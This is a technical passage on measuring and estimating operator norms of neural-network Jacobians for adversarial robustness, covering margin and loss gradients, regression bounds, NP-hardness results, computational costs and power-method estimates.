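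‖J‖_F² = ‖J₀‖_F² + K‖r‖_2².

Most classifiers end in a linear layer. Subtracting the average row of its weight matrix from every row makes r zero without changing any prediction, so training with a Frobenius penalty can reduce r without increasing the cross-entropy loss.

The shared component matters more when a developer measures a network trained without such a penalty. Centring the last layer before measuring removes this component. In the example, the norms for q = 1, 2 and ∞ fall to 5, 3.54 and 2.5, and multiplying them by 1, √2 and 2 now gives exactly 5 in each case. With more than two classes, centring usually leaves some slack.

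### Using the loss as the only output

A developer can also treat the loss as the network's single output. The Jacobian then has one row, the gradient ∇ℓ(x) of the loss with respect to the input. Every ℓ_q norm of a single number is its absolute value, so the choice of q no longer matters, and the operator norm is ‖∇ℓ(x)‖_{p*}. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust*, show that the best attack of size ε on the linearised loss raises it by

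ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖_{p*},

with an error of order ε² for the true loss.

Penalising this gradient is a form of input-gradient regularisation. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trace the idea to Drucker and Le Cun, who introduced it in 1992 as double backpropagation, using a squared-error loss. Ross and Doshi-Velez use the cross-entropy loss and add λ‖∇ℓ(x)‖_2², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Their ℓ_2 norm does not match the ℓ_∞ signed-gradient attacks in their experiments.

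Roth and colleagues give the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits as s − t, where s is the vector of softmax probabilities and t has 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The input gradient is therefore Jᵀ(s − t). If c is the correct class, this can be rewritten as

∇ℓ(x) = −Σ_{j≠c} s_j (∇f_c − ∇f_j).

The loss gradient is a weighted sum of margin gradients, so changes shared by all the logits cancel. With two classes, it points along the gradient of the only margin. At the example input, the rival's probability is 0.475, and the ℓ_1 norm of the loss gradient is 0.475 × 5 ≈ 2.38.

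The weights s_j are a problem because they shrink as the network becomes more confident. Multiplying both logits in the example by 100 changes no predictions, and an ℓ_∞ attacker still needs a perturbation of 0.02, but the rival's probability falls to about 0.000045 and the norm of the loss gradient falls to 0.023. A developer who monitored only the loss gradient would mistake this hundredfold drop for an improvement in robustness.

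The same change makes estimates of the distance to a wrong prediction far too large. Finlay and colleagues estimate that distance as (ℓ_0 − ℓ(x)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖, where ℓ_0 is the smallest loss at which the network misclassifies the image. With two classes, ℓ_0 is log 2. The estimate is 0.0205 before the logits are scaled, which is very close to the true distance, and about 30.5 afterwards.

Ross and Doshi-Velez observed this failure in networks trained with defensive distillation. This method divides the logits by a constant (50 in their experiments) during training but not afterwards, which makes the logits entering the softmax 50 times larger. On two of their three image sets, the loss gradients became too small for the computer to represent, so a gradient attack usually returned the original image. Perturbations computed on other networks still fooled the distilled ones.

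One way to avoid the problem is to replace the true label with a uniform distribution over the classes. Ross and Doshi-Velez call the resulting penalty certainty sensitivity. It penalises the input gradient Jᵀ(s − 1/K), where 1/K is subtracted from every probability. This gradient vanishes when the network gives all classes equal probability, but high confidence no longer makes it vanish. In their comparison, penalising the ordinary loss gradient gave better robustness.

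Margin gradients can also cancel in the gradient of the loss. For example, a classifier with one input x might have logits 1, 10x and −10x, with the first class correct at x = 0. Moving x by 0.1 in either direction produces a tie. At x = 0, the other two classes have equal probabilities and their logits have opposite gradients, so the gradient of the loss is zero. After a tiny step to either side, the probabilities differ and the gradient points towards the nearer tie. An attack that starts from a random nearby point and takes several steps will therefore succeed, even though an input-gradient penalty at x = 0 would be zero.

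### The argument over the dominant direction

Roth and colleagues raise a related objection to input-gradient penalties. The input direction that changes the logits most in the ℓ_2 norm is Jᵀu, where u is the leading left singular vector of J. A single backward pass can compute Jᵀu if u is known, but the loss gradient uses s − t in place of u, and the two generally differ. Finding u takes repeated forward and backward passes, so Roth and colleagues conclude that penalising one loss gradient cannot adequately protect a network against iterative attacks.

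Their evidence is that perturbations from iterative attacks align strongly with the leading singular directions of the Jacobian. But they measured this alignment on the Jacobian of the last hidden layer, not the logits. None of the four types of training in their main comparison includes an input-gradient penalty, so the experiment supports their explanation but does not directly test their conclusion.

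In the running example, the loss gradient differs from the dominant direction and is better for changing the prediction. The spectral maximiser (0.974, 0.132, 0.132, 0.132) moves the logits by a Euclidean distance of 3.23 and changes the margin by 1.55. A unit step along the loss gradient, in the direction (2, −1, −1, −1), moves the logits by only 2.30 but changes the margin by √7 ≈ 2.65. Finding the dominant direction matters for keeping the logits as a whole stable, but logit differences are a better target for preserving the prediction than either the full spectral norm or a single loss gradient.

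### Regression

In regression, the output norm follows from the way the developer measures error. Amjad, Lyu and Rodrigues, in *Regression with Deep Neural Networks*, use the norm of the difference between the target y and the output f(x) as the loss. If that norm is ℓ_q and the target stays fixed, the triangle inequality gives

| ‖y − f(x + δ)‖_q − ‖y − f(x)‖_q | ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_q,

and the right side is at most ε‖J‖_{p→q} to first order. There is no extra factor as there was for margins. A developer who cares about the total absolute error should use q = 1, while q = 2 suits Euclidean error and q = ∞ suits the largest error in any output. For the running matrix and an ℓ_∞ attacker with ε = 1, these errors can grow by at most 7, 5 and 4. If the outputs have different units or tolerances, each should be divided by its tolerance before taking the norm.

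Amjad and colleagues use this reasoning to bound the gap between training and test error. They divide the space of examples into small cells and show that the losses of two examples in a cell of diameter ψ differ by at most (1 + L)ψ. Here L is the largest operator norm of the Jacobian over the convex hull of the inputs, and the 1 accounts for the difference between the targets. With ℓ_2 input and output norms, they therefore penalise the squared spectral norm of the Jacobian at the training points, and they test this penalty on image denoising.

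Such a penalty suits denoising because the correct output stays the same when the noise changes. In other regression problems, the correct output should change with the input. Sun's *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* studies networks that replace numerical solvers for differential equations. A perfect replacement would be as sensitive as the solver, so shrinking the network's own Jacobian could make the network less accurate. The paper instead considers J_E, the Jacobian of the error e(x), where e(x) is the network's output minus the solver's output at the same input.

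Sun's proposed robustness measure, the Jacobian-error metric, is ‖J_Eᵀe‖_2. This is the norm of the input gradient of ½‖e‖_2², a squared loss whose target changes with the input. Sun correlated this metric and two spectral norms with the increase in error under an attack. The Burgers results in the table cover six networks with 25 inputs each and use logarithms of both the measure and the error increase. The Navier–Stokes results cover 20 inputs to one network and don't use logarithms.

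| Equation and attack radius | ‖J_Eᵀe‖_2 | Spectral norm of J_E | Spectral norm of the network's Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, 0.005 | 0.997 | 0.963 | −0.266 |
| Burgers, 0.4 | 0.601 | 0.587 | 0.016 |
| Navier–Stokes, 8 | 0.900 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
| Navier–Stokes, 64 | 0.627 | 0.695 | 0.800 |

The near-perfect correlation in the first row is unsurprising, since the attack maximises the squared error and ‖J_Eᵀe‖_2 is by definition its first-order growth rate. The attack directions are more informative. On Burgers, the attack's perturbation lay at an average angle of about 39° to J_Eᵀe and about 75° to the leading singular direction of J_E. Sun also compared seven networks on a third equation, Darcy flow. The network whose error grew least under attack had the largest spectral norm of J_E, and the one whose error grew most had the smallest.

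These findings seem to contradict Roth and colleagues, but both follow from one expansion. If an error e changes linearly with Jacobian J, then

½‖e + Jδ‖_2² − ½‖e‖_2² = eᵀJδ + ½‖Jδ‖_2².

Under an ℓ_2 attacker with radius ε, the first term on the right can reach ε‖Jᵀe‖_2 and the second can reach ½ε²σ₁², where σ₁ is the spectral norm of J. For small ε the first term dominates unless Jᵀe is zero, so Sun's measure is the right one to predict how much an existing error will grow. Roth and colleagues' theorem concerns an attack that maximises the distance between the clean and perturbed logits. Because that distance starts at zero, only the second term remains, and for ℓ_2 norms the spectral norm determines the worst case exactly.

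The spectral norm can also matter when e is not zero. With the running matrix and e = (0.1, 0), the maximum of the second term exceeds that of the first once the radius passes about 0.038. This may partly explain why the spectral norms had the higher correlations at the largest Navier–Stokes radius, although the linear approximation is less reliable for such large perturbations.

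## Which norms can be computed exactly, and at what cost

The difficulty of computing the norm depends heavily on p and q. For p and q in {1, 2, ∞}, *A top nine list* (Lewis, 2023) proves a formula for each of the nine norms. Lewis notes that an earlier list by Drakakis and Pearlmutter omitted the 2→∞ norm and gave an incorrect formula for ∞→2. The table shows the correct formulas and their values for the running matrix J, with rows (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 0, 0). A sign vector is a vector in which each entry is 1 or −1.

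| | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | largest ℓ_1 norm of a column: 4 | largest ℓ_2 norm of a column: √10 ≈ 3.16 | largest absolute entry: 3 |
| p = 2 | largest ‖Jᵀu‖_2 over output sign vectors u: √19 ≈ 4.36 | largest singular value: 3.23 | largest ℓ_2 norm of a row: 3 |
| p = ∞ | largest ‖Jv‖_1 over input sign vectors v: 7 | largest ‖Jv‖_2 over input sign vectors v: 5 | largest ℓ_1 norm of a row: 4 |

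Six of these norms are easy to compute once J is available. Computing the 2→1, ∞→1 and ∞→2 norms exactly requires a search over sign vectors, whose number doubles with each extra entry.

### Where the formulas come from

By the triangle inequality, ‖Jv‖_q is a convex function of v, so its value at a weighted average of points is at most the weighted average of its values at those points. Every point of the ℓ_1 ball is a weighted average of the ball's corners, so the maximum over the ball occurs at a corner. J maps each corner to plus or minus one of J's columns. The 1→q norm is therefore the largest ℓ_q norm of a column, for every q and not only for the three in the table.

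The transpose identity from the first section turns this into a statement about rows:

‖J‖_{p→∞} = ‖Jᵀ‖_{1→p*} = the largest ℓ_{p*} norm of a row of J.

By the same convexity argument, the maximum over the ℓ_∞ ball occurs at one of its corners, which are the 2ⁿ sign vectors. Since v and −v give the same output norm, only half of them need to be checked. That means 8 vectors for the running matrix and 2³⁰⁷¹ for a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs.

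For q = 1, the search can take place on the output side instead. The ℓ_1 norm of Jv is the maximum of uᵀJv over sign vectors u with one entry per output, so

‖J‖_{p→1} = max over output sign vectors u of ‖Jᵀu‖_{p*}.

With two outputs, only u = (1, 1) and u = (1, −1) need checking. They give Jᵀu = (4, 1, 1, 1) and (−2, 1, 1, 1). The ℓ_2 norms are √19 and √7, and the ℓ_1 norms are 7 and 5, so the 2→1 norm is √19 and the ∞→1 norm is 7. Lewis writes the ∞→1 formula with input signs, but using output signs takes far less computation for a classifier with thousands of inputs and ten outputs.

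The search is easy for the running matrix because none of its entries are negative. The input change (1, 1, 1, 1) therefore raises both outputs as far as possible at once. Jacobians in practice have entries of both signs, which makes the search harder. An input change that raises one output may lower another, so the best signs for one output can conflict with those for the other.

### Three NP-hard norms

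A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009), in *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p≠1,2,∞*, credit Rohn (2000) with proving that computing the ∞→1 norm is NP-hard, and Steinberg's 2005 thesis with extending the result to every p→q norm with p > q, including 2→1 and ∞→2. Roth and colleagues also list these three norms as NP-hard in a table that cites Tropp's thesis.

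Hendrickx and Olshevsky give a short proof for p = ∞ that shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a graph, and build a matrix M with one column per vertex and one row per edge. Each row has 1 in the column of one endpoint of its edge, −1 in the column of the other, and 0 elsewhere. A sign vector v divides the vertices into two groups. The entry of Mv for an edge is ±2 if the edge joins the two groups and 0 if it doesn't, so if c edges join the groups, ‖Mv‖_q = 2c^{1/q}. It follows that

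‖M‖_{∞→q} = 2 · (largest possible c)^{1/q}.

In a triangle, any division of the vertices into two groups separates at most two of the three edges, so the ∞→1 norm is 4 and the ∞→2 norm is 2√2. For large graphs, finding the largest number of edges that a division can separate is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

The ∞→1 and ∞→2 norms are also hard to approximate. An algorithm approximates a norm within a factor C if its answer always lies between the norm and C times the norm. Håstad proved that approximating the maximum cut within any factor below 17/16 is NP-hard. By the formula above, it is also NP-hard to approximate the ∞→1 norm within any factor below 17/16, or the ∞→2 norm within any factor below √(17/16), which is about 1.03.

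Later work raised these thresholds. Bhattiprolu and colleagues prove that for p ≥ 2 ≥ q, approximating the p→q norm within any factor below 1/(γ_{p*}γ_q) is NP-hard. Here γ_r is the r-th root of the mean of |g|^r, where g is a standard normal variable, so γ_2 = 1 and γ_1 = √(2/π). Briët, Regev and Saket had already obtained the threshold for ∞→1. The table compares these thresholds with the best factors that Bhattiprolu and colleagues report for polynomial-time algorithms.

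| Norm | NP-hard below | Achievable in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| 2→1 | √(π/2) ≈ 1.253 | 1.253 |
| ∞→2 | √(π/2) ≈ 1.253 | 1.253 |
| ∞→1 | π/2 ≈ 1.571 | Grothendieck's constant, between 1.676 and 1.782 |

The algorithms rely on semidefinite relaxations, which replace the signs with vectors. For 2→1 and ∞→2, the two columns agree, so no polynomial-time algorithm can improve the guarantee unless P = NP. For ∞→1, a gap remains unless one assumes the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproven hypothesis about the difficulty of certain constraint problems, under which Raghavendra and Steurer closed it.

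The square roots in the first two rows arise because the square of the 2→1 norm of J is the ∞→1 norm of JJᵀ. The 2→1 norm is the maximum of ‖Jᵀu‖_2 over sign vectors u, and ‖Jᵀu‖_2² = uᵀ(JJᵀ)u. Since JJᵀ is positive semidefinite, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that using two different sign vectors on the left and right can't give a larger value. In the running example, JJᵀ has rows (4, 3) and (3, 9), and its ∞→1 norm is 19. *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* notes that approximating the ∞→1 norm to a fixed precision is NP-hard even for positive semidefinite matrices.

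All these theorems show that no fast algorithm can be accurate on every matrix when both dimensions grow. These are worst-case results, so the norm of a particular trained network's Jacobian may still be easy to compute.

### Other values of p and q

Hendrickx and Olshevsky report Steinberg's conjecture that the p→q norm can be computed in polynomial time only when p = 1, when q = ∞, or when p = q = 2. They added evidence for it by proving that, for every rational p other than 1 and 2, no algorithm can compute the p→p norm to relative error ε in time polynomial in the matrix size and 1/ε, unless P = NP. The table summarises later results.

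| Exponents | Status |
|---|---|
| p = 1, q = ∞, or p = q = 2 | polynomial time |
| p ≥ 2 ≥ q, except p = q = 2 | some constant factor achievable, smaller ones NP-hard |
| both above 2 with q finite, or both below 2 with p above 1 | every constant factor NP-hard |
| p = 2 and q between 2 and ∞, or the transposed case | open whether any constant factor is achievable |

Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan (2010) proved the result in the third row for p ≥ q > 2 in *Approximating Matrix p-norms*, and duality extends it to exponents below 2. Bhattiprolu and colleagues used a randomised reduction to prove the cases with p < q.

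For the last row, the 2→4 norm is the best-studied example. Guth, Maldague and Urschel (2023), in *Estimating the matrix p→q norm*, note that approximating it is NP-hard when the required precision increases polynomially with the matrix size. Hopkins and Tiegel (2026), in *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2→q Norm, and Applications*, achieve an approximation factor of d^{1/8} for a matrix with d columns. Their method improves on earlier work mainly when the matrix has many more rows than columns, but a classifier's Jacobian has the opposite shape. For a classifier with ten outputs, the spectral norm alone is within a factor of 10^{1/4} ≈ 1.78 of the 2→4 norm, because the ℓ_2 and ℓ_4 norms of a vector with ten entries differ by at most that factor. Hopkins and Tiegel credit Guth and colleagues with a factor of m^{1/12} for m rows, which is about 1.21 here.

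Some matrices with special structure have exact formulas for every p and q. Truong and Duong (2026), in *On the Induced Norms of Matrices and Grothendieck problems*, give one for rank-one matrices, which are products of a column and a row:

‖abᵀ‖_{p→q} = ‖a‖_q ‖b‖_{p*}.

This covers the two-class case. Subtracting the average row from a two-row Jacobian, as in the previous section, leaves two rows that are negatives of each other, so the matrix has rank one. For the running matrix, a = (−1, 1) and b = (1, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5), so the ∞→q norm is 2.5 · 2^{1/q}.

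Truong and Duong's other formulas need checking before use. One covers normalised Hadamard matrices, which have perpendicular rows of unit length and entries of equal absolute value. For a standard 4 × 4 example, it gives an ∞→1 norm of 2, but the input (1, 1, 1, −1) produces four outputs of absolute value 1, so the true norm is at least 4. The proof bounds the power q − 2 of a quantity from above by replacing the quantity with its maximum, which fails when q is below 2 because the exponent is negative.

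### Forming the Jacobian

Automatic differentiation computes Jᵀu for any output vector u in one backward pass, an operation called a vector–Jacobian product (VJP). If u has 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, the result is row i of J. Ten backward passes therefore give the entire Jacobian of a ten-class network, however many inputs it has. Forward-mode differentiation gives one column per pass, so a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has 3,072 inputs, would need 3,072 passes. A denoiser for images of the same size has as many outputs as inputs, so it needs 3,072 passes in either mode.

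The Jacobian of a classifier with 1,000 classes and 150,528 inputs takes up about 600 megabytes per image in 32-bit numbers, but a developer can compute many norms without storing the whole matrix. If the operator norm is the largest row norm, they can compute one row at a time and keep only the largest value so far. If it is the largest column norm, they can keep one running total (or maximum) per input as they go through the rows. Roth and colleagues formed full Jacobians of the last hidden layer for 200 test images and their adversarial counterparts because they wanted every singular value.

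The spectral norm is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, the matrix of inner products between all pairs of rows of J. For ten classes this matrix is 10 × 10, and standard routines can compute its largest eigenvalue to any desired precision.

### Why ten classes are easy for 2→1 and ∞→1

With ten outputs, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 output sign vectors u. Since u and −u give the same value, checking one from each pair, 2⁹ = 512 in total, gives the exact 2→1 and ∞→1 norms. Once J is in memory, this takes no further backward passes, because Jᵀu is a sum of the rows of J with plus or minus signs.

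Ordering the sign vectors so that each differs from the one before it in a single entry also saves work, because updating Jᵀu then means adding or subtracting twice one row of J. For a CIFAR-10 network, the updates and the ℓ_1 norms together take about three million additions, far fewer operations than a single pass through a typical image classifier. For the 2→1 norm, evaluating uᵀ(JJᵀ)u takes even less work, because JJᵀ is only a 10 × 10 matrix.

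The NP-hardness theorems don't rule out an efficient exact computation here, because the number of outputs is fixed. The running time is exponential in the number of classes but linear in the number of inputs. With 20 classes there are 524,288 sign vectors, which is manageable. With 30 there are about 537 million, so a developer might compute the norm once for a few images but not at every training step.

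### Why ∞→2 remains difficult

The same approach doesn't work for ∞→2. By duality,

‖J‖_{∞→2} = max over u with ‖u‖_2 = 1 of ‖Jᵀu‖_1.

The search in ten-dimensional output space is now over a sphere, which has no corners to check one by one. Searching over the inputs instead would mean checking 2³⁰⁷¹ corners, which is infeasible.

Most of those input corners can't be maximisers. If v is a maximiser and u points in the direction of Jv, each entry of v must have the same sign as the corresponding entry of Jᵀu, unless that entry is zero. As u moves around the sphere, the sign of entry i changes only when u crosses the plane perpendicular to column i. With n inputs and m outputs, n planes through the origin divide the output space into regions, and each region gives one candidate for v. Counting v and −v once, the number of candidates is at most

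C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, m−1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For 3,072 inputs, the total is 3,072 with two outputs and about 4.7 million with three, so the exact ∞→2 norm is within reach. With ten outputs it is about 6.6 × 10²⁵. Since the count grows like nᵐ⁻¹, the problem is technically solvable in polynomial time for any fixed number of outputs, but for ten classes the polynomial is useless in practice.

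A developer who can accept an error of up to about 25% can estimate the norm with less computation. The estimate uses every non-zero vector with ten entries from {−1, 0, 1}, scaled to unit length. Keeping one of each pair of opposites leaves 29,524 vectors. Every unit vector in ten dimensions has an inner product of at least 0.797 with one of these vectors or its negative, so the convex hull of the full set contains a ball of radius 0.797. By the convexity argument, the largest value of ‖Jᵀu‖_1 over the set is between 0.797 and 1 times the true norm, so multiplying it by 1.255 gives an upper bound. For the running matrix, the two-dimensional version of this set gives 7/√2 ≈ 4.95, and the true norm is 5.

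### From ten classes to a thousand

With 100 classes, computing the exact 2→1 or ∞→1 norm by enumeration would require checking 2⁹⁹ sign vectors, or about 6 × 10²⁹. At a billion per second, this would take about 20 trillion years. With 1,000 classes, enumeration is also infeasible, and a developer must use estimates or bounds.

The other norms can still be computed, but doing so can take many backward passes. An ordinary training step needs one backward pass, while an exact ∞→∞ norm for a 1,000-class network needs 1,000 for each image. Iterative methods that use only a few passes are more practical for training at that scale.

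For classification, the most useful quantity from the previous section is the largest margin gradient, ‖DJ‖_{p→∞}, which is tractable and takes one backward pass per rival class. Checking only the rivals with the highest logits takes fewer passes but gives a lower bound on the maximum over all rivals. The gradient of the loss takes a single pass for any number of classes.

The following table gives the cost per image for exact computation, assuming 3,072 inputs. Each entry starts with the number of backward passes.

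| Quantity | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient, any p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest margin gradient, any p | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| 1→q for any q, p→∞ for any p | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2→2 | 10, plus the top eigenvalue of a 10 × 10 matrix | 100, plus the top eigenvalue of a 100 × 100 matrix | 1,000, plus the top eigenvalue of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix |
| 2→1 and ∞→1 | 10, plus 512 sign vectors | 100, plus 2⁹⁹ sign vectors (infeasible) | 1,000, plus 2⁹⁹⁹ sign vectors (infeasible) |
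| ∞→2 | 10, plus up to 6.6 × 10²⁵ sign vectors (infeasible) | 100, plus a still larger search (infeasible) | 1,000, plus a still larger search (infeasible) |

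## Estimating the norm from matrix-vector products

When forming the full Jacobian is impractical, a developer can still estimate its norm by multiplying it by vectors. Even for a network with thousands of outputs, a few products per image often give a useful estimate. Most of these estimates can be too low but never too high, so a small value doesn't prove that the network is robust.

### The two products and what they cost

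The previous section used the vector–Jacobian product (VJP) Jᵀu, which takes one backward pass. The Jacobian–vector product (JVP) Jv is the first-order change in the outputs when the input changes by v. Forward-mode differentiation computes it in one forward pass by carrying the derivative through the layers together with the activations.

Neither a JVP nor a VJP requires forming J. The Jacobian of a ReLU network is W_L Φ_{L−1} ⋯ Φ_1 W_1. A JVP multiplies v by each of these matrices in turn, from W_1 to W_L. A VJP multiplies u by their transposes in the opposite order, from W_L to W_1. Every step multiplies a matrix by a single vector, so the amount of computation hardly depends on the number of outputs.

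Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025) write in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* that computing either Jv or Jᵀu takes roughly as much computation as one backward pass. An estimate that uses ten products therefore takes about ten backward passes, while computing the full Jacobian of a 1,000-class network takes 1,000. Software without forward-mode differentiation can still compute Jv, because vᵀ(Jᵀu) is linear in u and its gradient with respect to u is Jv.

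For the running example J, with rows (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 0, 0), the vector v = (1, 1, 1, −1) gives Jv = (2, 3), and u = (1, 1) gives Jᵀu = (4, 1, 1, 1). Both uᵀ(Jv) and (Jᵀu)ᵀv equal 5, as they must if the two products come from the same matrix. This check is worth repeating with random vectors whenever part of a system has a hand-written backward pass.

Bresch, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Matrix-free stochastic calculation of operator norms without using adjoints*, show that the usual iterative method can underestimate the spectral norm when the transpose is only approximate. The transpose of an exact image rotation is the rotation by the opposite angle, but on a pixel grid, interpolation makes this only approximately true. They rotated 25 × 25 pixel images by 45° and used the opposite rotation as the transpose. The iterative method gave a spectral norm of 1.00, but they found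 an image that the rotation stretched by a factor of 1.17.

### The generalised power method

The first section wrote the p→q norm as the maximum of uᵀJv over two vectors, with ‖v‖_p = 1 and ‖u‖_{q*} = 1. Maximising over both at once can be hard, but with one held fixed, the formula from the first section gives the best choice of the other, called the dual vector. The generalised power method alternates between the two. From a starting vector v, each iteration has four steps:

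1. Push v forward with a JVP: y = Jv.
2. Take the dual vector for q: u = sign(y) · |y|^{q−1} / ‖y‖_q^{q−1}.
3. Pull u back with a VJP: z = Jᵀu.
4. Take the dual vector for p: v = sign(z) · |z|^{p*−1} / ‖z‖_{p*}^{p*−1}.

The estimate of the norm is ‖Jv‖_q. For the three most common exponents, the updates are simple.

| Exponent | Step 2, with q equal to this exponent | Step 4, with p equal to this exponent |
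|---|---|---|
| 1 | the signs of y | ±1 at the largest entry of z, 0 elsewhere |
| 2 | y scaled to unit length | z scaled to unit length |
| ∞ | ±1 at the largest entry of y, 0 elsewhere | the signs of z |

"Largest" here means largest in absolute value, and ±1 takes the sign of that entry. If v′ is the vector after one iteration, then

‖Jv‖_q = uᵀJv = (Jᵀu)ᵀv ≤ ‖Jᵀu‖_{p*} = (Jᵀu)ᵀv′ = uᵀJv′ ≤ ‖Jv′‖_q,

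so the estimate never decreases. It also never exceeds the true norm, because it is the stretch of one particular unit vector and the norm is the maximum over all of them. Every estimate from this method is therefore a lower bound.

*The power method for l^p norms* (Boyd, 1974) introduced the iteration. *Estimating the matrix p-norm* (Higham, 1992) developed a version for p→p norms that chooses its starting vector carefully. Higham reports that this version nearly always reaches the requested accuracy, and proves that the estimate is within a factor n^{1−1/p} of the norm for a matrix with n columns. With p = 3 and 3,072 inputs, this factor is about 211, but applying the method to the transpose of a ten-class Jacobian reduces the factor to 10^{1/3} ≈ 2.15. The standard linear-algebra library LAPACK contains a related estimator for the 1→1 norm, which in practice is almost always within a factor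 of 3.

Roth and colleagues apply the same updates to the Jacobians of neural networks. They derive the updates from projected gradient ascent, in which each iteration moves v along the gradient of ‖Jv‖_q and then projects it to the nearest point of unit ℓ_p norm. As the step size tends to infinity, the previous v becomes negligible relative to the gradient step, and the update becomes step 4. They use this limit to connect the iteration with PGD attacks.

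When p = q = 2, the iteration is the ordinary power method for the largest singular value. On the running matrix, starting from (½, ½, ½, ½), it gives estimates of 2.5, 3.145, 3.220 and 3.2254, and the true spectral norm is 3.2257. Each iteration multiplies the size of the unwanted component of v, relative to the wanted one, by the ratio of the two eigenvalues of JJᵀ, 2.595/10.405 ≈ 0.25.

If the two largest eigenvalues are almost equal, v takes many iterations to converge. The estimate of the norm can still be good, since any mixture of the two leading directions is stretched by nearly the maximum amount. *Estimating the Largest Eigenvalue of a Positive Definite Matrix* (O'Leary, Stewart and Vandergraft, 1979) found that very few iterations often give a good value, even for large matrices. *Estimating an Eigenvector by the Power Method with a Random Start* (Del Corso) shows that the direction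 is harder to find. With a random start, the error in the largest eigenvalue has a bound that doesn't depend on the gap between eigenvalues, but no such bound exists for the eigenvector. A developer who needs the maximiser should therefore allow more iterations than one who needs only the norm.

### Starting points that lead to the wrong answer

For other exponents, the iteration may stop at a local maximum. For the ∞→1 norm of the running matrix, which is 7, both updates just take signs.

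| | Start at (1, 1, 1, −1) | Start at (1, −1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial estimate | 5 | 5 |
| Jv | (2, 3) | (−2, 3) |
| u | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Jᵀu | (4, 1, 1, 1) | (2, −1, −1, −1) |
| New v | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, −1, −1) |
| New estimate | 7 | 5 |

The first start reaches the true norm in one iteration. From the second, the iteration returns to the same vector, so the estimate stays at 5 however many iterations are run. Any small change to that vector within the ℓ_∞ ball lowers the output's ℓ_1 norm. With the same start, the ∞→2 iteration stays at √13 ≈ 3.61, although the true norm is 5.

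Restarting from another random vector can help. If the entries of v are independent Gaussians, the iteration for the ∞→1 norm fails when v₁ and the sum of all four entries have opposite signs, which happens with probability 1/3. Ten independent starts all fail with probability (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. Every estimate is a lower bound on the norm, so the developer can keep the largest. *How to compute hard-to-compute matrix norms* (2016) recommends this approach and notes that the iteration is fast enough to run from several thousand random starts.

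With ten classes, a developer can form J in ten backward passes and run the iteration on the stored matrix. This avoids a pass through the network for each product, which would make thousands of starts slow. For 3,072 inputs, a thousand starts of ten iterations each take about 600 million multiplications, comparable to one pass through a mid-sized image classifier. This makes it practical to estimate the ∞→2 norm, which is infeasible to compute exactly even with ten classes. The estimate and the upper bound from the previous section, which is at most about 25% too high, give a range that must contain the true norm.

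Tsyganov and colleagues give an even simpler failure, for the 2→∞ norm of the matrix

diag(2, 1), with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1).

The norm is the larger row length, 2. From a random v, the first product is (2v₁, v₂). If |v₂| > 2|v₁|, step 2 selects the second output, step 3 returns the second row, and v becomes (0, 1) or (0, −1). The estimate then stays at 1. For a Gaussian start, this happens with probability (2/π) arctan(½) ≈ 0.295. The iteration converges to the wrong value in these cases, although Tsyganov and colleagues describe it as diverging.

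The cause is easiest to see in terms of rows. After one iteration for the 2→∞ norm, v is a row r_i of J, scaled to unit length. The next iteration moves to another row r_j only if

|r_iᵀr_j| > ‖r_i‖_2².

If the rows are nearly perpendicular, this almost never happens and the method keeps the first row it selects. The iteration also never switches rows on the running matrix, because the rows' inner product, 3, is below both squared lengths, 4 and 9. As a result, about 36% of Gaussian starts give a norm of 2 instead of 3.

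More rows can make a random start much less likely to find the right row. For a diagonal matrix with 3,072 rows, one diagonal entry equal to 2 and the rest equal to 1, only about one start in 15 succeeds. The developer would need about 70 starts for a 99% chance of success, and could not know this number in advance for an unfamiliar matrix.

### When convergence is proved

The main guarantees apply to matrices without negative entries. For such a matrix, replacing every entry of v with its absolute value can't reduce any output norm. Some maximiser therefore has no negative entries, so it is enough to search over nonnegative vectors.

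Gautier, Hein and Tudisco (2020), in *Computing the norm of nonnegative matrices and the log-Sobolev constant*, review a series of theorems for nonnegative matrices, beginning with Boyd's. The strongest covers 1 < q ≤ p < ∞ and requires every input to affect some output. If q < p, the iteration converges to the true norm from any starting vector with only positive entries. If q = p, it also does so if JᵀJ is irreducible, meaning that the inputs can't be split into two groups with no output in common. Some of these norms are NP-hard to compute for general matrices, so the difficulty comes from having both positive and negative entries.

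The matrix in the running example satisfies both conditions because it has no negative entries and its first output depends on every input. The ∞→1 norm lies just outside the theorem's range, but the iteration still works from a positive starting vector. The starting vector that failed had negative entries. With a positive one, both outputs are positive, so u = (1, 1) and the next v is (1, 1, 1, 1).

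Gautier and colleagues extend the guarantee to some cases with q > p. They measure how strongly a matrix pulls positive vectors towards a common direction, using a number κ between 0 and 1, where smaller values mean a stronger pull. If JᵀJ is irreducible and

κ(J) κ(Jᵀ) (q − 1)/(p − 1) < 1,

the iteration converges from every positive start, and the bound on its error shrinks by at least this factor each time. For the matrix with rows (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5), κ is 1/3 for both the matrix and its transpose, so with p = 2 the guarantee holds for every q below 10. Above 10, they prove that the iteration has more than one positive stationary point, and the starting vector can then decide the result.

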